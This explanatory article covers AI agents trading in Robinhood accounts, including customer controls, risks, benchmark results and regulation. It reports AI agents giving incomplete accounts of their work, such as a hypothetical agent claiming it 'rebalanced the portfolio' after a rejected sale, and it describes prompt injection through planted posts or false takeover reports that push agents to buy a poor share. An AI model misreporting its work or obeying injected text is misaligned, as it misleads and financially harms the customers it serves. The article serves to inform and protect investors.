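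Robinhood reported over 70,000 agent accounts in July and over 150,000 in late September. Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the firms it lists, later cited company figures of about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades by notional value. Tenev said the accounts held over $250 million, which is an average of roughly $1,250 to $1,700 each and less than 0.1% of the assets on Robinhood's platform. Most customers seem to be experimenting with small sums.

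Robinhood said that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, a number that has been widely repeated. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool, so most of these events are probably not trades. Divided among 150,000 accounts, the figure comes to about 200 tool uses per account per day. That is far more than a customer would read, so much of an agent's work goes unseen.

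The broker Public introduced its own trading agents before Robinhood did. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), Public began its rollout on 31 March, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer later that month. Composer runs strategies that the customer has already reviewed, so it is closer to older trading software than to an agent that decides for itself. Webull lets customers connect an outside agent and use it to trade futures, which Robinhood's agents can't yet do.

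### The controls customers have

The main control is a separate account, because an agent can trade only with the money the customer has moved there. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected outside agent can read the positions, balances, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once the data reaches the company that runs the AI model, that company's terms govern it.

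Robinhood also restricts what an agent can trade. Finder reports that by November, agents could buy shares and trade options and cryptocurrency, but could not place an options order with several parts. This means an agent can't use a single order to open a put spread, the kind of trade in the 2020 Robinhood case. Agents also can't transfer or lend cryptocurrency. Roberts says customers of the in-app version can limit how much the agent trades at a time.

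Approval settings differ between Robinhood's in-app agents and outside agents. *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for the in-app agents, says approvals are on by default and customers can turn them off. Finder found that Robinhood was still rolling out the setting for outside agents. A customer without it can tell the agent to ask before every trade, but the agent may misunderstand or lose track of that instruction. A setting in the broker's own software doesn't depend on the agent following it. Robinhood lists no daily loss cap among its controls, so a customer who writes "stop if you lose 5%" is also relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

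Customers get a notification for every trade and can see the agent's activity and profit in the app. They can disconnect the agent with one tap, but this does less than a bank's kill function. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covers employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, pausing the agent prevents new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received. Customers' terms may differ, but it is safer to assume they don't. After disconnecting an agent, the customer should cancel any open orders in the app and then decide what to do with the agent's remaining positions.

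### From an instruction to a trade

In an example from Robinhood's help page, a customer tells the agent to buy $100 of an imaginary share, ROAR, whenever it falls by at least 2% in a day. Suppose the share closed at $50 yesterday and falls to $48.90 at noon today, a drop of 2.2%. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the tools available to an outside agent, from which one can reconstruct the likely path of the order:

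1. The customer writes the instruction. Before the agent starts, the customer can ask it to restate the plan in numbers, including the price it will measure the fall from and the most it will spend in a day.
2. The agent looks up the share, yesterday's closing price and the current price. The customer normally sees nothing at this stage, so an error here will only show up later.
3. The agent checks how much money is available and simulates the order. Robinhood's software returns any warnings to the agent, and the customer may depend on the agent to pass them on.
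4. If approvals are on, the customer sees the order and can reject it. This is the last chance to stop it before it reaches the market.
5. The agent places the order, and some or all of it fills.
6. The customer gets a notification, and the order appears in the account's activity list. The customer can now compare it with the plan from the first step.

In May, Robinhood promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", which leaves open when a customer can count on seeing one.

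The first check is the most useful, because the instruction has at least two reasonable meanings. The customer probably wants one $100 purchase per day of falling prices. But if the agent checks the price every minute and the share stays below $49 all afternoon, it could buy $100 of shares each minute and empty a $2,000 account within 20 minutes. This is plausible, because the employee agreement allowed automated tasks to run every minute. The customer could remove the ambiguity by writing "Buy $100 of ROAR at most once a day, if it trades at least 2% below the previous day's close."

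### Can customers leave an agent alone?

Robinhood advertises agents that trade around the clock and look for opportunities "while you sleep". The feature that would make this easiest, Loops, lets an agent carry out a standing instruction repeatedly, but at the end of October Robinhood still listed it as coming soon.

According to its risk warnings, however, customers are responsible for monitoring their positions and making sure that the agent works as intended, even though agents' strategies may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. A customer who believed the advertising could neglect these responsibilities.

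An agent that needs approval for each trade can't trade while the customer is asleep. If it finds a trade at 3 a.m., the request waits until the customer wakes up, when the price may have changed. A customer who wants overnight trading therefore has to turn approvals off, which removes the best safeguard when nobody is watching. The employee agreement warned that with approvals off, a user may also never see the quotes and disclosures that normally appear before a trade.

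How often a customer needs to check the account depends on how much the agent could lose between checks. Someone with $500 in the account, no borrowed money and no great need for the $500 can reasonably check once a week. With $50,000, a week is much too long. Keeping the agent's money in a separate account makes this choice fairly simple, because an agent that can only buy shares with cash can't lose more than the balance. It can lose more if the account can borrow. The employee agreement allowed margin accounts and warned that losses could exceed the original investment.

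### What preset limits miss

The table compares three controls: the balance of the separate account, a size limit on each order, and customer approval of every trade.

| What goes wrong | Account balance | Order limit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders $20,000 of shares instead of $200 | Caps the loss | Stops the order | Probably catches it |
| It buys $100 every minute instead of once a day | Caps the loss | Misses it | Catches it after a few requests |
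| It trades too often, at a small cost each time | Caps the loss | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| Hostile text persuades it to buy a poor share | Caps the loss | Misses a small order | Catches it if the customer questions the reason |
| It fails to sell when it should | Caps the loss | Misses it | Misses it, as no request appears |
| It reveals data about other accounts | No help | No help | No help |

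Repeated small losses are the easiest to overlook. Suppose an agent with $5,000 makes a $1,000 trade every ten minutes, and each trade costs $1 because the buying price is slightly above the selling price. At 39 trades a day, the account would lose $39 a day, or about $780 in a month of 20 trading days, almost 16% of its value. Each trade looks ordinary in its notification, so the customer would notice the problem only by adding up the trades or comparing the balance with the previous month's.

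Subscriptions have a similar effect on small accounts. Robinhood sells data services for its agents at $5 to $30 a month. A $10 monthly subscription costs 9.6% of a $1,250 balance each year, before any charge for using the AI model.

A newer danger is *prompt injection*, in which someone writes text containing instructions for an AI model, hoping it will follow them as if they came from its user. An agent that researches shares is exposed to this because it reads news articles and social media posts, and anyone can write a post. Someone who owns a thinly traded share could publish a page telling agents to buy it. If 5,000 agents each bought $200 of the share, an amount within their limits, they would add $1 million of demand, and the owner could sell to them at a higher price.

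A false report of a takeover could have the same effect as text containing a command if the agent treats it as news. Customers with approvals turned on would see the order, but the agent would probably give a plausible explanation based on the report, and people often accept such advice too readily. Checking the company's own website for the news is better than asking the agent whether it is sure.

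A customer can reduce both risks by giving the agent a list of permitted shares and having it ignore social media. The list works best if the broker's software enforces it, since hostile text may also cause the agent to ignore its user's instructions.

### Checking the agent's report against the record

After a day of trading, a customer may ask the agent what it did. The answer is the model's own description of its work, which can be wrong or incomplete even if the broker's systems processed every trade correctly.

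*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The tests did not involve trading, and Robinhood's demonstration used different models, so the results don't provide an error rate for trading agents. But trading agents meet similar obstacles, such as a price they can't retrieve or an order that the broker rejects.

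Suppose a customer asks an agent to sell $1,000 of one stock and buy $1,000 of another. The broker rejects the sale, the purchase goes through using spare cash, and the agent reports that it has "rebalanced the portfolio". The customer thinks the risk is unchanged, but now owns $1,000 more in shares. The order history would show that the sale was rejected and the purchase was filled.

The customer should open that history in the broker's app rather than ask the agent to fetch it, because the agent can misread or leave out what the broker's software returns. For each trade, the customer compares the share, direction, filled quantity and price with the agent's report, then checks that the positions and cash match both the history and the report. This takes a few minutes for an account with a handful of trades a week.

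The broker's record contains the orders the agent placed but not those it should have placed. If the agent was supposed to sell and never tried, the customer can discover this only by comparing the record with the original instruction, which is a good reason to keep a dated copy of the instruction.

A copy would also help in a dispute. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what it did. This seems feasible with the in-app agent, but conversations with an outside agent take place on another company's systems, and Robinhood doesn't explain how its staff would see all of them. Telling the agent about a problem also may not count as making a complaint, since under the employee agreement the agent didn't record complaints or pass them on.

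### How well language models have traded

The published tests give customers little reason to expect a profit. *StockBench* (2025) gave language models an imaginary $100,000 to trade the stocks of 20 large US companies over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. Most struggled to beat buying and holding the same stocks.

In *Alpha Arena*, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures from 17 October to 3 November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained 22% and a DeepSeek model gained 5%, while models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI lost between 31% and 63%. The six accounts together lost 28%. The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best, because the contest lasted less than three weeks and the models could enlarge their bets with borrowed money. Nof1's observations of the models' behavior are more useful. In early trials, models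 traded so often for small gains that fees wiped out the gains. Several also misread a list of prices that ran from newest to oldest, although the instructions explained the order.

Both tests were short, and testing a language model on older data creates another problem. Its training data may include accounts of past price moves, so its apparent predictions may partly reproduce that information. Even so, longer tests have been discouraging. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested strategies based on language models over two decades and more than 100 shares, and found that the advantages reported in earlier, narrower studies shrank considerably.

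The evidence from 2026 is thin. Neither the strategies in Gençay's experiment nor the Claude portfolio on Autopilot gave clear evidence of skill.

The models now available to customers are much more capable than those of 2025 and probably make fewer mistakes such as reading a price list backwards. But a better model does not guarantee a profit, since other traders can use the same model and the price may already reflect the information it uses. None of these tests measured whether a private customer who supervises an agent does better than one who doesn't.

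### Who answers for the agent's trades

Robinhood's terms treat all investment decisions as the customer's own, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) notes that this applies even to trades the agent makes with approvals off. Robinhood also says that it does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Roberts reports that the firm does not consider hosting them to be financial advice, and that it likens an agent's suggestion to one from the internet or a friend.

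The comparison to a friend is weaker because a friend, unlike an agent, can't place the order. It also fits an outside agent better than the in-app version, because Robinhood chooses which models are available in the app and supplies their tools. It is uncertain how a court or regulator would weigh these differences.

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about AI agents that trade for customers. The group, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July. They asked whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, such as supervision or acting in the customer's best interest. They also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required approval procedures, transaction logs, or limits on funding, positions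 and order sizes. Other questions covered prompt injection and the risk that agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way and make prices more volatile.

The Market Access Rule requires US brokers to run automatic checks on the orders they send to an exchange, whether a person or an agent wrote them. These checks can stop an order with a wildly wrong price, but probably not a $100 purchase repeated every minute.

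FINRA addressed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, before Robinhood opened trading to them. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* summarises FINRA's concerns that agents may act without a person's approval, go beyond what the user intended, make decisions that are hard to follow, or leak sensitive data. General-purpose agents may also lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks. FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and work out where people need to oversee them. Robinhood keeps records of the agents' orders but declines to monitor the agents themselves, which seems hard to reconcile with the recommendation to track what they do.

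The firms argue that agents give ordinary customers tools that Tenev describes as "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". Foster and Sherman partly agree, writing that AI may help investors compare strategies and make better-informed decisions. Robinhood also points out that customers were already connecting agents to brokerage accounts through workarounds and unofficial software. An official connection with a separate account and a record of every order is very likely safer.

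The comparison with hedge funds leaves out the colleagues who watch and challenge a professional trader.
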